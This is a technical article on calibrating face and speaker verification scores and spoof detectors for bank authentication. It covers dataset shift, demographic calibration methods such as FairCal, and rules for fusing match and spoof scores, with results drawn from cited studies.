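Calibration made the probabilities worse for the strongest detector, which is built on the pretrained speech model WavLM, raising its ECE from 0.045 to 0.108. The average EER within the eight tests stayed at 5.0%, but the EER over all recordings together rose from 6.7% to 11.8%. The eight fitted functions must have assigned quite different probabilities to the same raw score, depending on which synthesis method was missing from the calibration data. The comparison is slightly biased against calibration because the uncalibrated detector was the best of 22 training runs, judged on these same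 recordings.

A simpler detector in the same study ranked most spoofs from one synthesis method, A12, above most genuine recordings, an error that no increasing map of its scores can correct. It gave these spoofs an average bona fide probability of 0.945, compared with 0.627 for genuine speech, and its EER on them was 81%. The researchers also scored each recording by finding the ten most similar recordings in a reference collection without A12 spoofs and measuring how strongly the bona fide ones predominated. This similarity score had an EER of 2.0% on A12, and a calibrator that combined several scores had an EER of 6.4%. But on another method, A11, the similarity score did worse than the simpler detector, with an EER of 24.7% compared with 6.4%.

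*From Scores to Evidence* also reports 60 runs of detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 and tested on other collections. The median EER was 24.6% on In-the-Wild and 22.3% on ASVspoof 2021, but the median ECE was 0.26 and 0.60 respectively. Almost all of the 2021 recordings are spoofs, which probably explains part of the difference in ECE. It also means that an ECE of 0.60 implies a typical run gave the average spoof a bona fide probability above 0.5. Zhou and Wang's detector made the opposite error on recordings from the same collection, rejecting too much genuine speech. A bank therefore cannot assume that new conditions will make a detector stricter.

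### Calibrating with unrelated images

Developers can also try to prepare a calibration function for changes they can't foresee. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from recognising animals to assessing X-rays, and tested them under realistic changes such as a new scanner or hospital. Calibration functions worked best under these changes when the researchers added unrelated photos of textures to the calibration data. An amount equal to about 10% of the ordinary calibration set worked well for most methods and tasks.

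A method's complexity mattered little once it could use texture photos. Plain temperature scaling with these photos did at least as well as a method designed for changing conditions. The photos helped even with medical images, which they hardly resemble.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data, probably because the unrelated images lead to a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. Lower confidence improves calibration if the model makes more mistakes in the new setting, but otherwise worsens it. The texture photos also often worsened calibration when the researchers averaged the outputs of several models. Calibrating each model on ordinary data before averaging worked better.

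Roschewitz and colleagues did not test biometric systems, and their remedy is less attractive for a bank that uses a threshold. If the bank accepts only samples with a bona fide probability of at least 0.99, the logit must reach 4.6 at temperature 1 and 9.2 at temperature 2. In a case like Zhou and Wang's, a bank that raised the temperature would therefore reject genuine speakers even more often, unless it also lowered the threshold.

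### What a small labelled sample buys

A few labelled samples from the new setting can reveal a badly placed threshold. At the error rate measured on ASVspoof 2019, Zhou and Wang's detector should almost never reject any of 20 genuine recordings. It would reject about 16 of 20 from In-the-Wild.

Somewhat more data can correct the threshold. Setting it with labels for the whole collection reduces the average error from 39.5% to about 11% on In-the-Wild and from 17.1% to about 8% on the 2021 recordings. With fewer samples, the threshold is less precise. If a bank sets it to reject 5% of 200 genuine samples, it will usually reject between 2% and 8% of later ones. Genuine samples are fairly easy to collect, for instance from customers who visit a branch, but they don't show how many spoofs the new threshold accepts.

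Parlayıcı and colleagues fitted new comparator thresholds for a false match rate of 1% on just 500 photos. These photos form 124,750 pairs, but each photo appears in 499 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the researchers treat the sample size as 500. That is too few photos to set a reliable threshold for NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, because only about 12 pairs would score above the threshold and a few unusual photos could account for them all.

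A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the prior when spoofs are rare. If one attempt in a thousand is a spoof, a random sample of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none. The bank would do better to estimate the share of spoofs from confirmed fraud cases over a longer period, although this misses undetected spoofs.

Moving the threshold can't reduce the overlap between the classes, however many labels the bank collects. To reduce the overlap, the bank would have to retrain the detector or add information that its score leaves out.

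## Calibration by image quality, recording condition and demographic group

When calibration errors cancel out across groups of customers, correcting them requires information not contained in the similarity score, such as image sharpness, recording length or the positions of the two embeddings.

### Right on average, wrong for both groups

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers, and half of the verification attempts in each group are genuine. All scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Genuine scores have a mean of 0.5 in both groups, but impostor scores have a mean of 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, perhaps because the comparator was trained on fewer faces like those in group B. The bank fits one calibration function to both groups together.

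| Similarity | Stated match probability | True share in group A | True share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.994 | 0.9997 | 0.989 |

Every stated probability that a match is correct is accurate for the two groups combined, but too low for A and too high for B. At a similarity of 0.40, the bank expects 11% of matches to be wrong, but 2% are wrong in A and 18% in B. A threshold of 0.40 rejects the same share of genuine customers in both groups but accepts 17 times as many impostors in B. If the bank also declines to decide when its confidence is low, it will do so at different rates in the two groups.

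A face comparator can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within demographic groups. Salvador and colleagues tested a FaceNet network on RFW, a collection of 23,541 pairs of photos labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. They measured calibration with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which sorts the pairs by predicted probability, keeps running totals of the probabilities and of the actual matches, and takes the largest gap between the totals as a percentage of all pairs. With one calibration function for all groups, the error was 0.78% overall, but 12.06% for Caucasian pairs and about 6% for African and Asian pairs. The error was largest for Caucasian pairs because the network was most accurate on them and the function understated that accuracy. Brown and Russell also tested FaceNet on RFW and found that a single function gave match probabilities that were too low for Caucasian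 pairs and too high for Asian pairs.

### Adding quality to the score

Speaker verification has a simple way to use more than the score. Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2021), in *Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information*, give it as

$$\ell = w_s s + \mathbf{w}_q^{\top}\mathbf{q} + b$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, $\mathbf{q}$ is a list of quality measures, and $b$ is an offset. Developers fit the weights by logistic regression, as they would a slope and an offset alone.

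For faces, $q$ could be the lower of the two images' recognisability values. Suppose the fitted formula is $\ell=20s+10q-13$. A blurred pair of images of two strangers has a similarity of 0.45 and a $q$ of 0.4, so its LLR is 0. A sharp pair of images of one customer has a similarity of 0.40 and a $q$ of 0.8, so its LLR is 3. The raw scores rank the strangers higher, as can happen when both faces are unrecognisable, and the formula reverses the order. The formula can reorder only pairs of different quality. This reordering can lower the equal error rate (EER), which no strictly increasing function of the score alone can do.

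Cumani and Sarni (2023), in *The Distributions of Uncalibrated Speaker Verification Scores*, cut telephone recordings to between 3 and 30 seconds and calibrated several comparators to test the effect of recording length. For one comparator, calibrating with only a slope and an offset left the EER at 6.8% and gave a Cllr of 0.264. Adding a duration term lowered the EER to 6.1% and the Cllr to 0.245. The best possible increasing map of the original scores would have done slightly worse, since their minimum Cllr was 0.246.

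However, an added term is poorly suited to short recordings, which contain less evidence for either answer and so should have LLRs closer to zero. If a long recording would give LLRs of 4 for the right speaker and −4 for an impostor, a short one should perhaps give 2 and −2, and no single offset produces both. This may explain why adding a duration term to another of Cumani and Sarni's comparators cut its EER from 5.6% to 4.7% but raised the actual detection cost from 0.466 to 0.484.

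Cumani and Sarni's own method treats a short recording as a noisier one. The variance assumed for a recording of $D$ seconds is

$$w(D)=w_0+\frac{\psi}{D+\eta}$$

where $w_0$, $\psi$ and $\eta$ come from the calibration data. For the same comparator, this gave an EER of 4.6% and a detection cost of 0.454.

### The same voice in two languages

If a customer enrols in French and later speaks English, the comparator tends to give her too low a score. Thienpondt and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most people speak one language, so the network may treat the language as part of the voice. They added to the calibration formula a measure of how much the two recordings differ in language, taken from a separate language classifier. They started with 100,000 comparisons, half of them genuine and half across languages, discarded those with the most extreme language similarities,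 and fitted the formula on the rest.

The table shows EERs on the validation set of a 2021 challenge with many cross-language comparisons, and on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard test with few.

| Added to score and duration | Cross-language validation set | VoxCeleb1-O |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.11% | 0.50% |
| Same language or not | 1.84% | 0.58% |
| Difference between language probabilities | 1.67% | 0.59% |
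| Distance between language embeddings | 1.63% | 0.55% |

The yes-or-no measure helped least, probably because it discards the classifier's uncertainty and any similarity between languages. On VoxCeleb1-O, the classifier's errors outweighed the benefit of its information, and the minimum detection cost rose from 0.038 to 0.054 even with the best measure.

The gain also shrank on the challenge's test set. Using language information in both training and calibration lowered the EER only from 2.78% to 2.72%, though the minimum detection cost fell by 11.7%. Thienpondt and colleagues suspect that the test clips, many under four seconds, were too short for the language classifier. A quality measure is itself a model's output and can fail under the conditions it is meant to correct for.

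### Letting the condition set the slope

Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, let the recording condition change the slope as well as the offset:

$$\ell=\alpha(z_1,z_2)\,s+\beta(z_1,z_2)$$

A first stage of this kind takes the lengths of the two recordings as $z_1$ and $z_2$. Longer recordings generally received steeper slopes and therefore stronger LLRs. A second stage takes six numbers computed from each voice embedding. Training finds whichever six numbers make the LLRs more accurate, so nobody has to label recordings as noisy or as telephone speech.

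The system had a lower Cllr than PLDA, the usual statistical method for comparing voice embeddings, on every evaluation set, by up to 85%. Its Cllr was also always below that of a system that ignores the recordings, which was not true of PLDA with a single calibration function. The system still had a sizeable calibration loss on some sets.

To improve results consistently on unfamiliar conditions, Ferrer and colleagues had to train the comparison and the condition-dependent calibration together, on recordings from six varied sources. When they kept the PLDA parameters fixed and trained only the calibration stages, results did not improve consistently. Training on the six sources instead of VoxCeleb alone made results 16% worse on VoxCeleb-like recordings but much better on others.

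Choosing the final model was also difficult. Cllr on unfamiliar recordings varied widely from one training step to the next while the minimum Cllr barely changed, so the steps were mostly shifting and stretching the scores. Ferrer and colleagues therefore used some recordings from conditions absent from the training data to choose among training steps and among 20 random starts, which a bank with only one kind of recording could not do.

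### FairCal: one calibration function per cluster

FairCal, the method of Salvador and colleagues, applies a similar idea to demographic groups without asking anyone's ethnicity. It works on top of a finished face network:

1. The K-means algorithm divides the embeddings of the calibration photos into 100 clusters of nearby points.
2. Each cluster gets its own calibration set, containing every pair with at least one photo in that cluster.
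3. Each set gets its own beta calibration, an increasing function with three parameters for scores between 0 and 1.
4. A new pair gets the probability from its cluster's function. If its two photos are in different clusters, the system averages the two probabilities, weighted by the sizes of the calibration sets.

If the two photos being compared fall in clusters with 3,000 and 1,000 calibration pairs, and the clusters' calibration functions return 0.9 and 0.7, the weighted average is 0.85. The larger cluster gets more weight, so a correction learned for a rare kind of face counts for less when the other photo shows a common kind.

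The clusters partly follow visible traits. One contained Indian men with moustaches and another young Asian women with dark hair.

Salvador and colleagues compared FairCal with several earlier methods. AGENDA and PASS train a small network to remove demographic information from the embeddings. FTC replaces cosine similarity with a small network trained using a fairness penalty. GST sets a threshold for each labelled group, and FSN shifts the scores in each cluster to give equal false match rates (FMRs) at one chosen setting. "Oracle" is FairCal with true demographic groups in place of clusters. For methods that don't produce probabilities, the researchers applied a single beta calibration to the scores. The table shows the calibration error on RFW with FaceNet.

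| Method | Uses group labels | All pairs | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function for everyone | no | 0.78 | 6.16 | 5.74 | 12.06 | 1.53 |
| AGENDA | in training | 1.02 | 3.66 | 6.97 | 13.76 | 6.46 |
| PASS | in training | 0.81 | 7.08 | 8.97 | 12.01 | 4.32 |
| FTC | in training | 1.12 | 5.13 | 5.41 | 10.19 | 2.02 |
| GST | in training and use | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.66 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
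| FSN | no | 0.77 | 1.27 | 1.62 | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| FairCal | no | 0.81 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| Oracle | in training and use | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

FairCal removed most of the error in three groups and slightly raised it in the fourth. FSN, an older method that also needs no labels, performed almost as well.

The benefit depended on the network. The next table includes BFW, a larger collection of 890,347 pairs that Salvador and colleagues divided by ethnicity and gender. The FMR gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a group's FMR and the overall rate of 1%.

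| Photos and network | Mean group calibration error: one function | FairCal | Oracle | FMR gap: one function | FairCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, FaceNet | 6.37 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| BFW, weaker FaceNet | 6.77 | 3.09 | 2.23 | 2.42 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BFW, ArcFace | 2.57 | 2.49 | 1.41 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

With ArcFace, the most accurate of these networks, FairCal's clustering hardly improved calibration, but using the true demographic labels nearly halved the calibration error. For Asian women, the error fell from 5.30 to 4.79 with FairCal and to 1.93 with the labels. The clusters evidently did not reflect some of the differences recorded in the labels.

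### Newer networks and a continuous version

Brown and Russell tested FairCal again in 2026 on three newer networks. At an FMR of 0.1%, FairCal raised the share of genuine pairs accepted in eight of nine combinations of network and collection. The gains were 0.2 percentage points or less on BFW and between 1.0 and 4.2 points on RFW. These results are better evidence that FairCal helps separate genuine from impostor pairs than that it improves calibration, which acceptance rates don't measure.

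Brown and Russell object that FairCal depends on the number of clusters and changes abruptly at their borders. Salvador and colleagues had found their results robust to that number. Brown and Russell's alternative, Adaptive Calibration, uses the midpoint $m$ between the two embeddings. Its simplest version is

$$p=\sigma\left(w_s s+\mathbf{w}_m^{\top}m+b\right)$$

which is the quality-aware formula with a location in place of a quality measure.

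No version did best in every test. The linear version accepted more genuine pairs than FairCal on LFW but fewer than the raw cosine on BFW. Another version, which adds the local density of embeddings, matched or barely beat FairCal on BFW, but on RFW with the MagFace network it accepted 46.6% of genuine pairs, compared with 49.6% for the raw cosine and 52.2% for FairCal.

The most flexible version, a small neural network with about 527,000 parameters, did worse than the raw cosine in all nine combinations. On LFW, which has only 6,000 pairs, it cut AdaFace's acceptance rate from 88.7% to 47.0%. Overfitting is the likely reason, and Brown and Russell themselves warn that this version is large for small calibration sets.

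### Few samples in the tail

Dividing the data makes errors at strict thresholds harder to measure. RFW has about 2,900 impostor pairs per ethnic group, and Salvador and colleagues tested on five parts in turn, each with about 590 of those pairs. At an overall FMR of 0.1%, less than one false match is expected per group in each part. Even if the groups' true rates were identical, chance would produce an average gap of roughly 0.1 percentage points. The measured gap was 0.10 with a single calibration function and 0.09 with FairCal, so this test can't show whether FairCal helped at that threshold. At an FMR of 1%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.3. FairCal's gap was close to that, at 0.28, while the single function's was well above it, at 0.68, so the improvement at this threshold looks real.

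Fitting a separate calibration function to each cluster is even harder. With 100 clusters, each function on RFW was fitted to at most about 190 impostor pairs on average. That is too few to measure errors at NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, so the probabilities there would come from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from observed errors.

A bank may also care about overlapping groups, such as older women with dark skin photographed on cheap phones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, instead requires one predictor to be calibrated on every group in a large collection.

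Calibrating scores for each group takes more data than calibrating them only for the population as a whole. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labelled samples needed for a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the whole population or for a fixed number of groups. If the number of groups may grow as the target error shrinks, the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples instead of four.

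*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) says that the calibration guarantee is weaker for smaller groups and absent for groups that the input doesn't identify. For example, if a guarantee limits the average error across all comparisons to 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of them could have an average error of 0.5.

### When equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

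A bank might want its probabilities to be calibrated in every group and its false match and false non-match rates to be equal across groups. Salvador and colleagues, citing earlier proofs, state that all three properties can hold together only under very strict conditions, such as a perfect classifier.

One is a difference in priors. Let $\pi$ be the share of genuine attempts in a group and $v$ the share of acceptances that are correct. Counting the accepted attempts of each kind gives

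$$\mathrm{FMR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNMR})$$

If two groups have the same $v$ (below 1) but different $\pi$, they can't have both the same FMR and the same false non-match rate (FNMR), unless the system accepts no one.

The other source is a difference in separability. Each group has its own trade-off between FMR and FNMR, and calibration within the group does not change it. Two groups can have the same FMR and the same FNMR only at a point where their trade-off curves meet.

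The table shows both cases. In the first two rows, both groups have the scores given above for group A, but 50% of attempts are genuine in A and 90% in B. In the last two rows, 50% of attempts are genuine in both groups, but B has the higher impostor scores from the opening example. Each group has its own correct calibration function in every row.

| Difference | Rule for accepting | FMR in A | FMR in B | FNMR in A | FNMR in B |
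|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | match probability at least 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| Prior | LLR at least 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Separability | LLR at least 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Separability | thresholds chosen for equal FMR | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

When only the priors differ, a common LLR threshold gives both groups the same error rates and the LLRs remain calibrated, but 2.3% of acceptances are wrong in A and 0.3% in B. When separability differs, no threshold on B's scores matches both of A's error rates. The bank could worsen its decisions for A until the error rates matched, which Brown and Russell call "leveling down", or find a comparator that works better for B.

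Salvador and colleagues prioritize equal false match rates (FMRs) in policing, where a false match can lead to a false arrest, and note that false rejections may matter more for entry to an office. They present FairCal as achieving both calibration and equal FMRs. The third row shows that calibration doesn't guarantee equal FMRs, so FairCal's smaller FMR gaps are a result for the particular networks and photos tested.

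### A good-quality spoof

Quality-aware calibration treats clear samples as more trustworthy. This is reasonable for the bona fide samples developers fit it on, but an attacker can also produce a clear sample. In the face example, the customer's own pictures had a similarity of 0.40 and a quality of 0.8, which gave an LLR of 3. A sharp, evenly lit synthetic portrait of her with the same similarity and a quality of 0.9 would have an LLR of 4.

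An attacker who uses a cloned voice can also make the recording long, quiet and in the language of enrolment. The quality measures would describe that recording accurately, but the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) they adjust would still not account for the possibility of a spoof.

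## Combining a match score with a spoof score

A bank's comparator and attack detector each return a score, but the customer gets a single answer. The rule that combines the scores determines whether a strong match can outweigh a spoof warning. Most of the research is on voices, but the rules use only the two scores, so they also apply to faces.

### Three cases and two actions

A login attempt can be genuine (bona fide and matching), an impostor's (bona fide and not matching) or a spoof. The bank should reject a spoof whether or not it resembles the customer, so spoofs form a single class. The bank can only accept or reject, which leaves three possible errors, each with its own cost:

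| True case | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | $C_g$ |
| Impostor | $C_n$ | 0 |
| Spoof | $C_s$ | 0 |

Let $P_g$, $P_n$ and $P_s$ be the probabilities of the three cases given the sample. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, show that the bank minimises its expected cost by accepting when

$$C_g P_g > C_n P_n + C_s P_s$$

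If all errors cost the same, the bank should accept only when the attempt is more likely genuine than not.

### A threshold for each score

A system with a separate threshold for each score is a cascade. In *t-DCF*, Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) consider running the detector first, the comparator first or both at once. All three versions accept the same attempts, though running one model first can reduce the other's computation.

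Kinnunen and colleagues treat the detector's and the comparator's errors as independent, so if the detector rejects 3% of genuine attempts and the comparator rejects 2%, the cascade rejects 4.9%. In the worst case they consider, spoofs match as well as genuine attempts do, so a comparator that rejects 1% of genuine attempts accepts 99% of the spoofs that get past the detector.

A cascade doesn't need the scores to be on a common scale, because it never compares them. Its weakness is that an attempt can narrowly pass both tests and still probably not be genuine. Suppose the bank sets one threshold to minimise errors in separating genuine attempts from impostors, and the other to minimise errors in separating genuine attempts from spoofs. It then accepts an attempt with probabilities of 0.34 for genuine, 0.33 for impostor and 0.33 for spoof, although about two-thirds of such attempts are not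 genuine.

### Why raw scores cannot sensibly be added

Many systems add the two scores and apply one threshold to the sum. Cosine match scores can differ by at most 2, while a spoof detector's logits may range over 20 units or more, so the detector's score dominates the sum.

With the comparator and detector from the earlier examples, a customer in poor light gets a cosine of 0.5 and a logit of 7. An impostor showing his own face in good light gets a cosine of 0.1 and a logit of 10. The sums are 7.5 and 10.1, so the impostor ranks higher.

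Calibration turns the cosine $s$ into a match LLR of $40(s-0.3)$ and the logit $z$ into a bona fide LLR of $0.5z-3$. The customer's LLRs are 8 and 0.5, which add up to 8.5. The impostor's are −8 and 2, which add up to −6. Each calibration function preserved the order of its own scores, but together they reversed the order of the sums. A cosine difference of 0.1 counts as much as a logit difference of 0.1 in the raw sum, but as much as a logit difference of 8 after calibration.

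Rescaling the scores to similar ranges partly solves the problem. It keeps one score from dominating the other, but it doesn't ensure that equal differences in the scores represent equal evidence. *WeDefense*, for instance, can rescale several detectors' scores to run from 0 to 1 and then average them. It also offers logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score and produces a calibrated result.

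### Why adding calibrated scores can still go wrong

If a bank checked both a face and a voice, it could add the two match LLRs, provided the evidence was independent, because both compare "same person" with "different people". But the comparator and the spoof detector compare a genuine attempt with different alternatives, an impostor's attempt for the comparator and a spoof for the detector.

Wang and colleagues show what happens when a system adds these LLRs anyway and sets the threshold by the natural analogy with the two-class rule. It accepts when

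$$P_g^2 > P_n P_s$$

If an attempt has probabilities of 0.05 for spoof, 0.65 for impostor and 0.30 for genuine, the linear rule accepts it because the square of 0.30, which is 0.09, is greater than the product of the other two, which is 0.0325. The cost-minimising rule rejects it because 0.30 is less than 0.70.

The linear rule can do much worse when one of the alternatives is nearly impossible. If the probabilities are 0.98 for spoof, 0.0001 for impostor and 0.0199 for genuine, the rule still accepts the speaker. A good clone of the customer's voice can produce this pattern, since the close match makes an ordinary impostor very unlikely.

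### The non-linear rule

The cost-minimising rule can also be written with the two LLRs. Let $\ell_m$ be the match LLR, $\ell_b$ the bona fide LLR, and $\rho$ the share of spoofs among all attempts that the bank should reject. With equal costs, the fused score is

$$s=-\log\left[(1-\rho)e^{-\ell_m}+\rho e^{-\ell_b}\right]$$

The combined score is a log-likelihood ratio that compares a genuine attempt with the mixture of impostors and spoofs. Its threshold is the usual $\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are genuine.

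Now take a match LLR of 8 and a bona fide LLR of −2. Their sum is 6, which looks like strong evidence for the customer. If impostors and spoofs are equally common, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the non-linear score is

$$-\log\left(0.5e^{-8}+0.5e^{2}\right)\approx-1.3$$

The first term is tiny and the second is about 3.7, so the spoof score determines the result. Raising the match LLR to 20 would raise the sum to 18 but leave the non-linear score at about −1.3. With $\rho=0.5$, that score can never exceed the lower of the two LLRs by more than 0.69.

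The table compares the rules when half of all attempts are genuine, a quarter are by impostors and a quarter are spoofs, and all errors count equally. The cascade uses a threshold of −0.69 for each LLR, the linear rule uses −1.39 for their sum, and the non-linear rule uses 0.

| Match LLR | Bona fide LLR | Cascade | Sum | Non-linear score | Chance that the attempt is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
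| 8 | −2 | reject | 6.0, accept | −1.3, reject | 21% |
| −1.47 | 1.10 | reject | −0.37, accept | −0.85, reject | 30% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | accept | −1.0, accept | −0.5, reject | 38% |
| 8 | 6 | accept | 14.0, accept | 6.6, accept | 99.9% |

The second row is the earlier example with probabilities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. The cascade goes wrong only in the third row, where both scores are weak. On a graph of the two LLRs, the cascade's acceptance boundary is a square corner, the non-linear rule's is a rounded corner, and the linear rule's is a diagonal line. A cascade with well-chosen thresholds is therefore closer to the ideal than a sum is.

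### What calibration changed in practice

Wang and colleagues tested these rules on the database from a 2022 challenge for speaker verification under spoofing. Their comparator used cosine similarity, and their detector was a small neural network on top of AASIST's embeddings. They compared three ways of fusing the scores, the first of which was to add the raw scores. For the other two, they modelled the pair of scores in each of the three classes with a bell-shaped distribution, calculated two LLRs from those distributions, and fused the LLRs by either the linear or the non-linear rule. They then repeated each test with a slope and an offset fitted to the scores or LLRs before fusion. The results are averages over six training runs.

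| Fusion | Calibrated first? | EER | Cllr | Minimum Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | no | 20.46% | 2.17 | 0.52 |
| Sum of scores | yes | 2.73% | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Sum of LLRs | no | 3.31% | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| Sum of LLRs | yes | 1.56% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Non-linear | no | 1.44% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Non-linear | yes | 1.43% | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Calibrating the two scores before adding them cut the minimum Cllr from 0.52 to 0.11. Applying an increasing function to the sum afterwards could not have lowered the minimum Cllr. A measure that applies a separate threshold to each score, as a cascade does, was 2.10% with or without calibration.

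Calibration made little difference to the non-linear rule here, probably because the bell-shaped distributions had already turned both scores into measures of evidence. *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2025) uses a similar method, which has one model per class and produces a single log-likelihood ratio (LLR). Wang and colleagues prove that the version with bell-shaped distributions is the same as their non-linear rule.

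The non-linear rule's advantage over the calibrated sum of LLRs (1.43% against 1.56%) is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a straight line may separate the classes in this database well enough. Simpler fixes also ranked the attempts well. For example, passing the detector's logit through a sigmoid before adding it to the cosine gave an EER of 1.60%. However, its Cllr was 0.96, so the result was nearly useless as an LLR.

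These EERs pool impostors and spoofs into one class. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, strongly discourage this, because the result depends on how many of each the test set happens to contain. Their alternative, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), makes the weights explicit:

$$\text{a-DCF}(t)=C_g\pi_g P_{\mathrm{miss}}(t)+C_n\pi_n P_{\mathrm{fa},n}(t)+C_s\pi_s P_{\mathrm{fa},s}(t)$$

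At threshold $t$, the three error rates are the shares of genuine attempts rejected, impostors accepted and spoofs accepted. The evaluator chooses the costs and the priors $\pi$ to suit the application. The t-DCF, an older cost function from Kinnunen and colleagues, needs two scores and assumes a cascade, while the a-DCF works for any system that outputs a single score.

### Calibrating both scores together

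In *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a team led from Brno University of Technology (BUT), fitted both calibration functions at once. They put the two calibrated LLRs into the non-linear formula and used logistic regression to choose both slopes and both offsets, so that the fused LLR was as accurate as possible. The minimum a-DCF on the development set fell from 0.179 to 0.169. Because minimum a-DCF is measured at the best threshold, the improvement came from better ranking.

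The evidence is limited because the team ran this comparison with only one detector and did not test other ways of combining the scores. Replacing that detector with a better one lowered the cost much further, to 0.127.

Fitting each calibration function separately before the joint fit may add nothing. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) got an a-DCF of 0.02747 whether or not they calibrated the detector first. This is expected, because applying a slope and an offset twice is equivalent to applying a single slope and offset. However, they calibrated on data that included the test recordings, and they warn that the joint fit might be numerically harder on more difficult data.

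In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues went further and trained parts of the models together with the fusion. They kept the large embedding networks fixed and trained a weight for each dimension of the voice embedding, a small spoof-detection network, and the two calibration functions. The training loss combined cross-entropy with the a-DCF. The a-DCF is computed by counting errors, so it changes in steps and has no useful slope for training. They therefore replaced each step with a sigmoid, as in the earlier *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024).

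They found a much larger advantage for non-linear fusion than Wang and colleagues did. On the ASVspoof 5 development set, with separately trained models and calibrated scores, the minimum a-DCF was 0.721 for the linear rule and 0.366 for the non-linear one. The spoofs in this collection are harder to detect, so the two scores probably conflict more often.

The next table compares evaluation-set results for joint training and for non-linear fusion of separately trained models. The actual a-DCF uses a threshold fixed on the development set.

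| Training | Minimum a-DCF | Actual a-DCF | EER against impostors | EER against spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.251 | 0.251 | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Joint | 0.196 | 0.210 | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Joint training made the system better at stopping spoofs but nearly twice as bad at telling speakers apart. This tradeoff arose because the chosen costs and priors gave accepted spoofs twice the weight of accepted impostors. A bank more worried about relatives using each other's accounts than about spoofs might prefer the separately trained system. Kurnaz and colleagues list a challenge entry that did better than both, combining 12 systems to reach 0.076.

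Calibration lowered the detector's Cllr from 7.08 to 0.37 but the comparator's only from 0.86 to 0.83. Kurnaz and colleagues attribute the small change to cosine scores already being relatively well calibrated. This explanation is hard to accept, since 0.83 is close to the uninformative value of 1, and a calibrated comparator with an EER of 8% should have a Cllr of about 0.3. The joint loss rewards good decisions from the fused score, even if the comparator's output remains a poor LLR.

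### The assumed share of spoofs

With two classes, the LLR does not depend on the prior, but the non-linear rule's score depends on $\rho$. Changing $\rho$ can even reverse the order of two attempts. At $\rho=0.09$, an attempt with a match LLR of 8 and a bona fide LLR of −2 scores 0.4, while an attempt with the two values swapped scores −1.9. At $\rho=0.84$, the first attempt scores −1.8 and the second −0.2. A vendor would therefore do better to supply both LLRs and let each bank fuse them.

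Wang and colleagues chose $\rho$ by trying different values on development data. Rohdin and colleagues instead calculated it from the stated costs and priors, multiplying each class's prior by the cost of an error on that class and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If impostors and spoofs are equally common but accepting a spoof costs twice as much as accepting an impostor, the effective $\rho$ is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

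Kinnunen and colleagues argue that nobody can determine how often spoofing happens, since anyone who could reliably detect and count the attacks would hardly need further research on them. They propose assuming a reasonable value instead. Their banking example tries spoof shares of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with 99% of the remaining attempts genuine. The table applies those shares to the attempt with a match LLR of 8 and a bona fide LLR of −2, when either kind of wrong acceptance is weighted ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection.

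| Share of spoofs | $\rho$ | Chance that this attempt is a spoof | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.7% | accept |
| 1% | 0.50 | 7% | accept |
| 5% | 0.84 | 28% | reject |

A bank that assumes $\rho$ is 0.1% when it is actually 5% accepts such attempts, at about four times the expected cost of rejecting them. If it assumes 5% when $\rho$ is actually 0.1%, it rejects them, at about 13 times the expected cost of accepting them. These ratios are specific to attempts with these two scores. When both LLRs are strongly positive or strongly negative, a moderate error in $\rho$ does not change the decision.

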